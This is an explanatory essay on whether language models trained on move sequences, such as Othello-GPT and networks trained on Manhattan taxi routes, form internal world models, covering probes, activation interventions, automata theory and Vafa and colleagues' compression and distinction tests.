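# Do language models' world models map reality, or only the actions open to them?

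## What it means for a language model to have a world model

A world model is a system's internal representation of the states of some domain and how those states change, which the system can use to predict or act. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire world models when they are trained to predict the next piece of text.

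Much of the evidence comes from networks that never handled ordinary language. Researchers trained one of them, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and then found the state of the board in its internal calculations. Others trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. Those networks gave almost faultless directions, but the directions implied a street plan that could not exist. The two results seem to conflict, partly because different authors use the term "world model" to mean different things.

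### Predictions and the numbers behind them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in a game, moves. It uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the data, and repeats this over a very large number of sequences. Because this procedure uses only tokens, a representation of the world they describe can arise only because it improves the model's predictions.

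The network turns its input into probabilities through many layers of calculation. The numbers it computes in these layers are its activations, and they differ from one input to the next. Researchers look for a world model in them using a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact about the world from the activations. For Othello, they run many games through the network, record the activations after each move, and label each record with the true content of a given square. They fit the probe to some of the records and test it on the rest. They usually keep the probe very simple, often just a weighted sum of activations, because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

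A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as the edited content implies. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates both methods with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network produced negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it produced positive ones. The neuron does not determine which character comes next, so it explains only one aspect of the output.

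The usual alternative to a world model is a heuristic, a local rule that gives the right answer in many cases without representing the whole state. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training photographs, rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions, and the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Another network played the video game Breakout skilfully, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. A network can therefore be highly accurate on familiar data and still have a very poor grasp of the domain.

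### Two worlds recorded as moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters mark the columns, and numbers mark the rows from the top. The game begins with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's discs. The player then turns over all the discs trapped this way. A player who has no such move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

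In the Othello opening d3, c5, d6, Black's disc on d3 traps the white disc on d4 against the black one on d5, so d4 turns black. White replies on c5 and traps d5 against the white disc on e5, so d5 turns white. Black now has five legal moves (b6, c6, d6, e6 and f6) and chooses d6, which traps d5 again and turns it back to black. The disc on d5 has changed colour twice, although no move can be played there because the square is occupied from the start. A network trained on such games receives only the three move tokens, without the board or any indication of whose turn it is.

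Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides into sequences of the same sort. They took the pick-up and drop-off points from real rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each stretch has a compass direction, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A route is written as its origin and destination, followed by one direction for each stretch and an end marker. An invented example is "1207, 3391, N, N, W, N, end". Whether W is possible after the second N depends on which intersection the taxi has reached, which the sequence does not state.

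The state in the taxi data is the current intersection together with the destination, because the end marker is valid only on arrival. There are about 21 million such combinations. The taxi sequences contain more information about the state than the Othello games do, since they name the start and the goal, but a network can infer everything in between only from the turns. In both domains the tokens are actions, and the state they act on is hidden.

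### Competing definitions

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. In 1948, Edward Tolman argued that rats form cognitive maps. Rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which is hard to explain if they had learned only a chain of turns. The dispute about Othello and Manhattan involves much the same contrast between a map and a learned chain of actions.

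One of the more demanding current definitions comes from *From task structures to world models* (2023), by the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul. They describe world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real things and processes. Mitchell quotes a fuller wording of theirs, "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations". A representation preserves structure when the relations among its parts match relations in the world, as distances on a street plan match distances in the city. It is behaviorally efficacious when it affects what the system does. The model need not be complete, and Yildirim and Paul observe that a coarse one is good enough for most tasks.

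Mitchell takes a definition from *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) that requires a world model to preserve causal structure only "as far as is necessitated by the tasks an agent needs to perform". Under this definition, a network that retains just enough structure to choose its next move might already qualify, which makes the contrast between an accurate map and a set of rules tied to actions much weaker.

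Li and colleagues offer a formal definition. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data it gives rise to, and f₁ the part of the network that turns data into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is itself a simple description of the world, one that a person could understand. In Othello, w is a game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves, φ(w) is the content of the squares, and g is the probe. In practice the equality need hold only approximately.

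On its own, this condition is easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add others. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same facts straight from the input. Statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography, so finding geographical information in a language model's activations does not show that the network learned it. They call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent which they are, but that representation is not emergent because the output already gives the label.

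This definition concerns what happens inside the network. Vafa and colleagues use one based only on behaviour, under which a model recovers the world if it can generate all the valid sequences and no others. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete look-up table meets the behavioural definition, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network that encoded the Othello board in one group of neurons and chose its moves with another could meet the internal definition and still make illegal moves.

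Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, instead ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. In Mitchell's summary, the weakest is a look-up table, which stores answers to a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator that includes gravity.

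In Othello, a representation of the current board is a map. A network that also represents how each move changes the board has something like an orrery, and one that could work out play under an altered rule would be closer to a simulator. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires only a map, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Evidence that meets their definition is therefore not enough to show a world model in the fuller sense, which includes how states change.

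### Decodable states and usable ones

van Duijn and colleagues reduce this variety to a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense requires only that a probe can read the state of the world from the network's activations. The strong sense adds that the representation is coherent, that the network causally uses it, and that it supports generalisation to new situations. Coherence here means that all the network's outputs fit one consistent set of states and transitions, rather than many local fragments.

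The weak sense is easy to satisfy. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman explains that a variable Y carries information about X whenever knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. This means that I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is above zero, where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. On his account, the map represents the streets and not the ink because he can navigate by the streets it shows, because doing so lets him find his way reliably even when conditions vary a little, and because the map plays a causal part in that navigation.

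Experiments confirm that a network can encode a state and make little use of it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random walk over a grid whose points were named after fruits. The task was to name the fruit two steps to the right of another. A probe recovered the grid's layout about equally well whether or not the prompt included worked examples from other grids, but the models answered better with the examples. With the examples, erasing the decoded layout from the activations also hurt performance more, relative to erasing a random portion of the same size. The examples seem to have made the models rely more on a layout they already encoded.

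Coherence can also fail independently. In the Manhattan study, probes could usually identify the taxi's current intersection even in models whose implied street map was impossible. A model can also meet the strong sense only partly. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which work only on some inputs, and speculate that nothing more general will be found in general-purpose systems.

### What "only a mapping onto possible actions" can mean

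Sceptics can accept that a network such as Othello-GPT produces legal moves but argue that it contains only a mapping onto possible actions, not a map. That phrase combines three separate claims: that the network keeps only the information needed for the next action, that it computes the state by local rules, and that the states its outputs imply are inconsistent. People can easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the others, but simple hypothetical networks show that each can be true when the other two are false.

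Suppose first that the network keeps only the information needed to determine the next action. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. Imagine a network with seven units, one for each column, that switch on only when their column is full. As long as no column is full, two boards with quite different numbers of discs produce identical activations, so the network has discarded most of the state. It still makes no mistakes, because at every step it reprocesses the entire list of moves and applies the game's own rule, which holds in every position. Its outputs are therefore consistent with a single game.

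The claim about local rules concerns how a network works out the board. In the Othello opening above, the rule "if White has played c5 and Black has not played d6, then d5 is white" is correct after d3, c5. It fails if Black continues with c6, which traps d5 along a diagonal and turns it black. More rules can cover that case and later ones. Since Othello games are finite, a large enough collection of such rules could in principle give the correct state of every square in every game. A network built this way would represent the whole board, including squares with no bearing on the next move, and its outputs would never conflict. But it would never apply the general rule about trapped discs, and it could fail from a different starting position.

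Finally, a network can be inconsistent even if it retains more information than the next turn requires and uses one procedure for the whole city. For example, it might store the taxi's position as a pair of coordinates, along with the destination, and update the position by a fixed distance for every turn. Because real blocks differ in length, two routes to the same corner can leave the network with different positions and therefore different sets of permitted turns, so no single street plan would fit all its directions.

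Trained networks are unlikely to be as tidy as these invented examples. Li and colleagues think many may combine a world model with assorted heuristics, and cite detailed studies of Othello-GPT that point to such a mixture.

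## The Othello evidence for an internal map

The best evidence that next-token training can produce an accurate map comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue lists of Othello moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built the network and asked whether it only memorises patterns in those lists or also tracks the board that the moves produce.

### Learning to make legal moves

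Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. After each layer, its activations at a given move are a list of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that hold discs from the start. Nothing in the design marks two squares as neighbours. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so before training the list for c4 is no closer to the one for c5 than to the one for h8.

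Li and colleagues prepared two sets of games. The championship set combined about 140,000 games between human players from two online archives, with four fifths used for training and the rest for testing. The synthetic set contained 20 million training games made up of random legal moves. Random play simplifies what the network has to learn, because legality alone determines which moves can come next.

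The researchers then gave the networks unseen games and checked at every step whether each network's most probable move was legal. The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the one trained on championship games 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%. The championship network had less than a hundredth as much training data as the synthetic one, and its games reflected strategy as well as the rules.

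Memorisation could in principle explain the low error rate. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of Black's four possible opening moves, which cuts away a quarter of the tree of possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. On test sequences absent from its training data, this network still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some of the resulting boards had probably appeared in its training games, because different orders of play can lead to the same position, as the sequences d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the network receives only lists of moves, never a board. To benefit from a familiar position, it would have to connect a new list of moves with an old one that leads to the same board, which it could not do just by memorising lists.

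Checking only the most probable move slightly overstates how well the network follows the rules. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the synthetic network gives to illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% at move 58. In late positions, a program that picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities would therefore break the rules much more often than 0.01% of the time.

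### Reading the board from the activations

The network's legal moves alone do not show how it finds them, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. It is easy to determine whether a square is occupied, since a square fills when its token appears in the list and then stays filled. A disc's colour is much harder to determine, because a later move on the far side of the board can change it.

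The first probes were linear. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three answers and outputs the answer with the largest sum. For the synthetic network, these probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, only a little better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

The result changed greatly when Li and colleagues added one hidden layer to the probe. This layer computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest. The nonlinear probe misread 1.7% of squares in the synthetic network at its best layer, 9.4% in the championship network and more than 25% in the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

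### Turning over a disc

To find out whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues changed it. After d3, c5, for example, Black can play b6, c6, d6, e6 or f6. If the disc on d5 were black instead of white, c6 and d6 would become illegal, because both depend on trapping that disc. Moves to b5 and f5 would become legal, because each would trap a white disc against d5. No real game reaches this altered position, since White always has at least three discs after its first move. If Othello-GPT uses an internal board, changing d5 in its activations should make it predict the new set of legal moves, even though the game moves it received have not changed.

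Li and colleagues made such changes by adjusting the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe gave the desired reading. Each step was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They edited the activations for the latest move in five successive layers. A single edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on information from earlier moves and partly restored the original disc.

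They scored the result on two sets of 1,000 cases, one with positions reachable by legal play and one with unreachable positions. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. In the d5 example, a network that ignored the edit would make four errors by including c6 and d6 and leaving out b5 and f5.

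The network's original predictions, scored against the altered boards, averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable positions and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. After the edits, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Every wrong move on the list displaces a right one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors is about one misplaced move in every 17 positions. The result for unreachable positions is particularly informative, because the network cannot have stored the right answers to boards that no game produces.

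Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move changed. In the synthetic network, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned some strategy.

### Did the probe work out the board itself?

Only a nonlinear probe could read the board, so van Duijn and colleagues caution that the probe may have computed the map itself rather than read it from the network.

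Two of the original results count against this objection. The same kind of probe failed on the random network, even though random activations also preserve some information about the moves. Edits chosen to change the probe's reading also produced the correct new moves, which we wouldn't expect if the board existed only in the probe. But these results don't rule out a weaker version of the objection, in which the network stores simpler facts about the game and the probe assembles the board from them.

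Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the synthetic network that Li and colleagues had trained, changing only the labels. Instead of labelling discs black or white, they labelled them "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, with the remaining squares labelled "empty". With these labels, a linear probe was enough to classify the squares. The table gives the share of squares each method classified correctly, using the best layer for methods that involved a probe.

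| Method | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| Most common state of that square at that point in a game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe for black and white, which scored 75%, seems to have detected which squares were occupied and little else. A probe that could tell which squares were empty but had to guess the colour of every disc would score about 76%, because it would be right about all the empty squares, roughly 53% of the total, and about half of the others.

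Nanda and colleagues then repeated the disc-flipping test with a much simpler edit. They changed each layer's activations by adding a multiple of a single list of numbers, the direction that the linear probe associated with "mine" or "yours". This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 without an edit. They could also remove a disc, which no move in Othello can do, by adding the direction for "empty", and the network's predictions changed accordingly.

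A linear probe has little room to calculate a board, so these results largely answer the objection. A high score could still be misleading if the list of moves alone made most squares easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple information from the input already achieves, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The useful quantity is

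(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

which is the fraction of the available improvement that the probe recovers. For Othello, Garg used as the floor a board on which discs never turn over. Such a board is right about every empty square and about any disc that still has its original colour. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the improvement available above that floor, so most of its success does depend on tracking which discs have turned.

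In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, another research group, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, also found a linear representation of the opposing pieces that affects the network's moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), such representations appear even in single-layer networks and become stronger in deeper ones.

### Is "mine and yours" less accurate than "black and white"?

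A sceptic might see the relative code as a sign that the network has something less than a map, since the labels depend on who is about to act. But the two codes contain the same information once the player to move is known. Let s describe a square in absolute terms, with +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If m is +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for "empty", then

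m = p × s.

Because p × p is always 1, multiplying both sides by p gives

s = p × m.

Either code can therefore replace the other without loss. After the moves d3 and c5, the disc on d4 is black and Black is to move, so it counts as "mine". Black then plays d6. The disc on d4 stays black, but it now counts as "yours" because White is to move. The same move turns the disc on d5 from white to black, yet that disc counts as "yours" both before and after, because the player to move has changed too. The two codes are like a street map with north at the top and one that turns to keep the driver's direction at the top. Both maps show the same streets, and anyone who knows the driver's heading can convert one into the other.

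The same equation explains why linear probes failed to find black and white. Even if p and m are each a weighted sum of the activations, their product is not. A single hidden layer can compute it, however, since

s = |p + m| − 1

gives the right answer in all six combinations of p and m, and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues used may well have done this small calculation. The objection was right to that extent, but the difficult part, working out which discs had turned over, had already happened in the network.

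If p is unknown, the relative code cannot distinguish a position with Black to move from the same position with every colour reversed and White to move. The two positions always have the same legal moves, so Othello-GPT does not need to tell them apart to predict what comes next. The nonlinear probe identified absolute colours with 98.7% accuracy, however, so the model's activations must contain enough information to do so. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, respond only to every second move. Some respond to the current player's moves and others to the opponent's.

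Counting moves is enough to tell whose turn it is, as long as nobody has passed. Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels by odd and even steps, so the labels can stop matching the actual player after a pass. Converting the code correctly in such a game requires working out from the moves and the rules that somebody passed.

The relative code suggests that training shaped the representation for predicting moves. But the probes read all 64 squares with very high accuracy, including many that don't affect the next move. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT keeps more information than it needs for its next action.

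### Agreement between different language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the question to seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained the models to predict Othello moves and concluded that the models also learn the layout of the board. Their main result is an accuracy of up to 99% in what they call unsupervised grounding.

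Their method compares models. Two networks can represent the same games in the same way but with different numbers, just as two people can draw the same town at different angles. The researchers therefore use an alignment procedure to find a transformation that brings one model's representations as close as possible to the other's, then measure how similar the two sets are. In the unsupervised version, the procedure has no matched pairs showing which items in the two models correspond.

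High similarity after alignment suggests that the models have found some of the same structure in the games, so that structure is less likely to be an accident of one network's design. But it does not show that the structure represents the board accurately. If two networks recorded who played on each square and never turned a disc over, their representations would align perfectly, but both would be wrong about many of the discs. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the representations with actual positions, as Li and Nanda did with their colleagues.

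The 99% figure appears in the abstract and introduction of Yuan and Søgaard's paper, but the highest similarity in their table of alignment results is 97.2%, and it measures agreement between models. That comparison used models trained on 20,000 games, a thousandth of the synthetic set that Li and colleagues used. With that much training, the models chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time on synthetic games. Models can evidently agree closely with one another while still making many mistakes about Othello. The study is useful evidence that different designs converge, but the case that models represent the board accurately depends much more on the probes and interventions in Othello-GPT.

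### Changing boards and late positions

The Othello-GPT experiments show that researchers can decode the board from the network's activations and that the network uses this information to predict moves. Each probe reading and each edit concerns a single position, so the experiments do not show that the network's predictions stay coherent over long continuations. Cao and colleagues argue that decoding the board reveals little about whether a network has captured the rules by which one position leads to the next.

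Nanda and colleagues have some evidence about the dynamics. Their linear probes could also identify which discs the latest move had turned over, with an F1 score, which penalises both missed discs and false alarms, of 97%. When the researchers removed this information for one disc, the network tended to predict moves as though the disc had not turned. The edit reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, but was less precise than changing the board directly.

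A person would work out the board by replaying the game and updating the position after each move. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a long game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need about as many layers as there are moves, and it has only eight. It must instead combine information from many moves at once, possibly with local rules like those that work for d5 after c5.

The network does not always seem to need a complete board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required the probes to read only 90% of the squares correctly,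 or only the squares that made the moves legal. They suggest that a nearly full board allows shortcuts, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway.

Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so the network was using that board. But the probes became less accurate near the end of the game, and Nanda and colleagues could not tell why. The network may not fully compute the board because the shortcuts are good enough, or it may have learned the shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board.

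## How the moves that can follow define a state

Unlike probes and interventions, which look inside a network, the test used by Vafa and colleagues compares the sequences of moves a model permits after different histories. The test can find a map even though it looks only at actions, because in a world with a finite number of states, the full set of permitted action sequences contains the same information as a map of how the states connect.

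### Worlds with a finite number of states

The tests apply to worlds that behave like a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with fixed rules for which state each permitted token leads to. In symbols, an automaton is

W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F),

where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of tokens, q₀ the starting state and F the set of valid states. The transition rule δ gives the next state, δ(q, a), for each state q and token a. A forbidden token leads to a reject state, which no later token can leave. "Deterministic" means that the same token in the same state always has the same result.

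A small version of the Connect-4 game described earlier has two columns, A and B, that hold two discs each. Players drop discs until both columns are full. Only the number of discs in each column affects what can follow, so the game has nine valid states, from (0, 0) for the empty board to (2, 2) for the full one. Token A leads from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but from (2, 0) it leads to the reject state because column A is full.

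### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

Let L be the set of all valid sequences. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if exactly the same continuations can follow them:

s₁ ~ s₂ if, for every sequence x, s₁x ∈ L exactly when s₂x ∈ L.

In the small game, the histories AB and BA are equivalent because both leave one disc in each column. The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that a finite automaton can generate L if and only if this relation sorts all histories into a finite number of groups. The smallest such automaton, called the minimal automaton, has one state for each group, and it is unique except for the names of its states. If L(q) is the set of non-empty sequences permitted from state q, then for any two valid states of a minimal automaton,

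q₁ ≠ q₂ implies L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂).

The theorem also gives a way to draw the map. Each group of equivalent histories is a place. If two histories have the same continuations, they still do after the token a is added to both, so a leads from every history in one group to the same next group. An arrow labelled a joins the first group to the next, and the arrows for every other group and token are drawn the same way. Someone with a complete list of valid taxi routes could use this method to reconstruct the street plan from the list alone.

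The resulting map has no street names or distances, and it merges states if the same sequences of moves can follow them. All full Othello boards become one state because no move can follow any of them, even if different players won. An Othello position also merges with its colour-reversed copy. A city with a regular, endless street grid would become a single state if its routes contained only turns. The end marker in the taxi data prevents this.

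### How far ahead the actions go

The permitted next moves alone often don't identify the state. In the small game, a player can choose A or B both on the empty board and when column A contains one disc. The two boards differ only in the longer sequences of moves they allow, since AA is possible on the empty board but not on the other.

Sorting the nine boards by their permitted next moves gives four groups: those with room in both columns, only in A, only in B, or in neither. Sorting them by the permitted sequences of up to two moves separates all nine. If each column could hold 1,000 discs, an empty column and a column with one disc would both accept 999 more, and only the empty column would accept a thousandth.

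The difference between a map of reality and a map of possible actions therefore depends partly on how far ahead the actions go. A model that retains only the legal next moves groups states coarsely, treating those with the same next moves as one, while a model that gets every continuation right has all the information in the map of reality. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report signs of the coarse grouping in networks trained on Othello.

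A related result applies to agents that pursue goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the current state and receives goals made up of as many as n successive sub-goals. They assume that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By offering it choices between goals and observing which it pursues, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

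√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0) and an action succeeds half the time, goals of depth 51 are enough to estimate P to within 0.1. But Richens and colleagues prove that if the agent is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices put no useful limit on P, so it can choose well at every step without its behaviour showing how the world changes.

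Training can also require a network to predict several tokens at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this with small networks and artificial street plans in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, to compare the activations for different routes with the same goal and the same next position. The average similarity rose from 0.22 with next-token training to 0.32 when the network predicted four tokens.

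Training a model to predict further ahead can also connect states that should stay separate. In a toy model with two separate paths to one endpoint, Zhong and colleagues found that training it to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from the start of one path to the middle of the other, even though no training sequence contained that link.

### Exact and nearly exact predictions

Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers an automaton if, after every history s that leads to a valid state q, it permits exactly the right continuations. With M(s) for the set of continuations the model permits after s, this means

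M(s) = L(q).

A model provably meets this condition if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every valid history it gives a positive probability to each permitted token and zero to each forbidden one. This is because a sequence is valid exactly when each of its tokens is permitted after the ones before it, so a model that is right about every next token is right about every sequence. For example, AB is valid from the empty board if A is permitted on the empty board and B is permitted on the board that A produces.

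This is compatible with the fact that the next moves at one moment don't identify the board. Exact prediction requires the model to be right after every history, including every continuation of the current one, so its later predictions count too. The seven-unit Connect-4 network imagined earlier recovers the game in this sense, although its activations at any one moment don't contain the whole board.

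Nearly exact prediction carries no such guarantee. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a Connect-4 grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows and a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 whatever has happened. The model has no information about the board. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of boards with no full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

Every move is legal on all of these boards, so the model makes a valid prediction in more than 99% of states. The states where the number of discs matters have almost no weight in the average.

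### The boundary between two states

To avoid this problem, Vafa and colleagues measure whether a model gets the differences between states right. They call the continuations that two states share the interior, which is

L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂).

The boundary contains the shortest sequences that distinguish the two states. A sequence x belongs to the boundary B(q₁, q₂) if q₁ permits it, q₂ does not, and both permit every shorter beginning of x.

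Let q₁ be the empty board in the two-column game and q₂ the board with one disc in A. The interior has eight sequences: A, B, AB, BA, BB, ABB, BAB and BBA. The boundary has six:

AA, ABA, BAA, ABBA, BABA, BBAA.

The last move in each of these sequences places a second disc in A, which would be the third disc in A on the board that already has one there. The sequence AAB also separates the boards, but it is not in the boundary because its prefix AA already separates them. The order of the states matters. B(q₂, q₁) is empty because any sequence that fits on the board with one disc also fits on the empty board.

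The interior of a pair of states, meaning the set of move sequences that fail to separate them, can be enormous. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards whose shortest separating sequence has four moves, but whose interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves.

A model has a boundary of its own. If s₁ and s₂ are histories that lead to q₁ and q₂, the model's boundary Bₘ(s₁, s₂) contains the shortest sequences that it permits after s₁ but not after s₂. Two fractions compare it with the true boundary. Writing X \ Y for everything in X that is not in Y,

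boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|.

The vertical bars denote the number of sequences in a set. Recall is the share of the true separating sequences that the model treats as separating. Precision is the share of the sequences the model treats as separating that actually separate the states.

A model that always permits both columns does not distinguish the empty board from the board with one disc. It permits all six boundary sequences after both histories, so its recall is 0/6. Now suppose a model follows a heuristic that forbids only a third consecutive disc in the same column. After the history A it forbids AA, which it permits on the empty board, but it permits the other five boundary sequences in both cases. Its recall is 1/6. Its precision is 1, because AA is the only sequence it treats differently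 on the two boards, and the game's rules treat AA differently too.

### Sequence compression and sequence distinction

The sequence distinction test applies these two fractions to pairs of different states. It measures whether the continuations the model permits differ in the right ways after histories that lead to different states.

The sequence compression test uses two different histories that lead to the same state, so the same continuations should follow both. The true boundary is therefore empty and recall is undefined, so the test reports only precision. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty, and 0 if the model permits even one continuation after the first history but not after the second.

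The histories AB and BA both lead to the board with one disc in each column. The heuristic against three in a row permits AA after AB but forbids it after BA, where it would make three As in a row. It fails the compression test because it permits different moves from the same board. The model that always permits both columns passes because the moves it permits never depend on the history. The table compares these two models with one that counts the discs correctly.

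| Model | Distinction recall, empty board against A | Distinction precision, empty board against A | Compression precision, AB against BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always permits both columns | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Forbids three in a row | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts the discs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither test is sufficient alone, because a model can score well on one while having no information about the state. Even together, the tests can miss errors because they compare only a sample of histories and continuations.

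Sampling is necessary because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. For compression, Vafa and colleagues generate 30 continuations after one history and check every token of each continuation after the other history. A single failure fails the pair, so extra samples can only lower the score. To find the true boundary between taxi states, they examine continuations of five tokens. Looking further ahead can change the score greatly. One taxi network scored 100% on compression when they compared only single next tokens, but 50% with full continuations.

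### The choice of threshold

Neural networks of this kind give every token at least a tiny probability, so under the literal definition they would permit every sequence. Vafa and colleagues therefore choose an acceptance threshold, ε, and count a sequence as permitted only if every token in it has a probability above ε. Their main results use ε = 0.01.

A high threshold ε can exclude legal moves that the model considers unlikely, while a low one can admit illegal moves and hide differences between states. In further tests on the taxi network trained on random walks, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised compression precision from 0.46 to 0.79 and reduced distinction recall only from 1.00 to 0.97. At 0.000001, compression precision reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every setting. That is correct by their strict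 standard, but how incoherent it appears depends heavily on ε.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test without one. They search for valid histories after which the model's chosen next move is illegal. A sound model generates only valid sequences, so one such history proves that the model is not sound. But a model that could generate only one legal move in each position would pass, so this test cannot show that a model's world model is complete.

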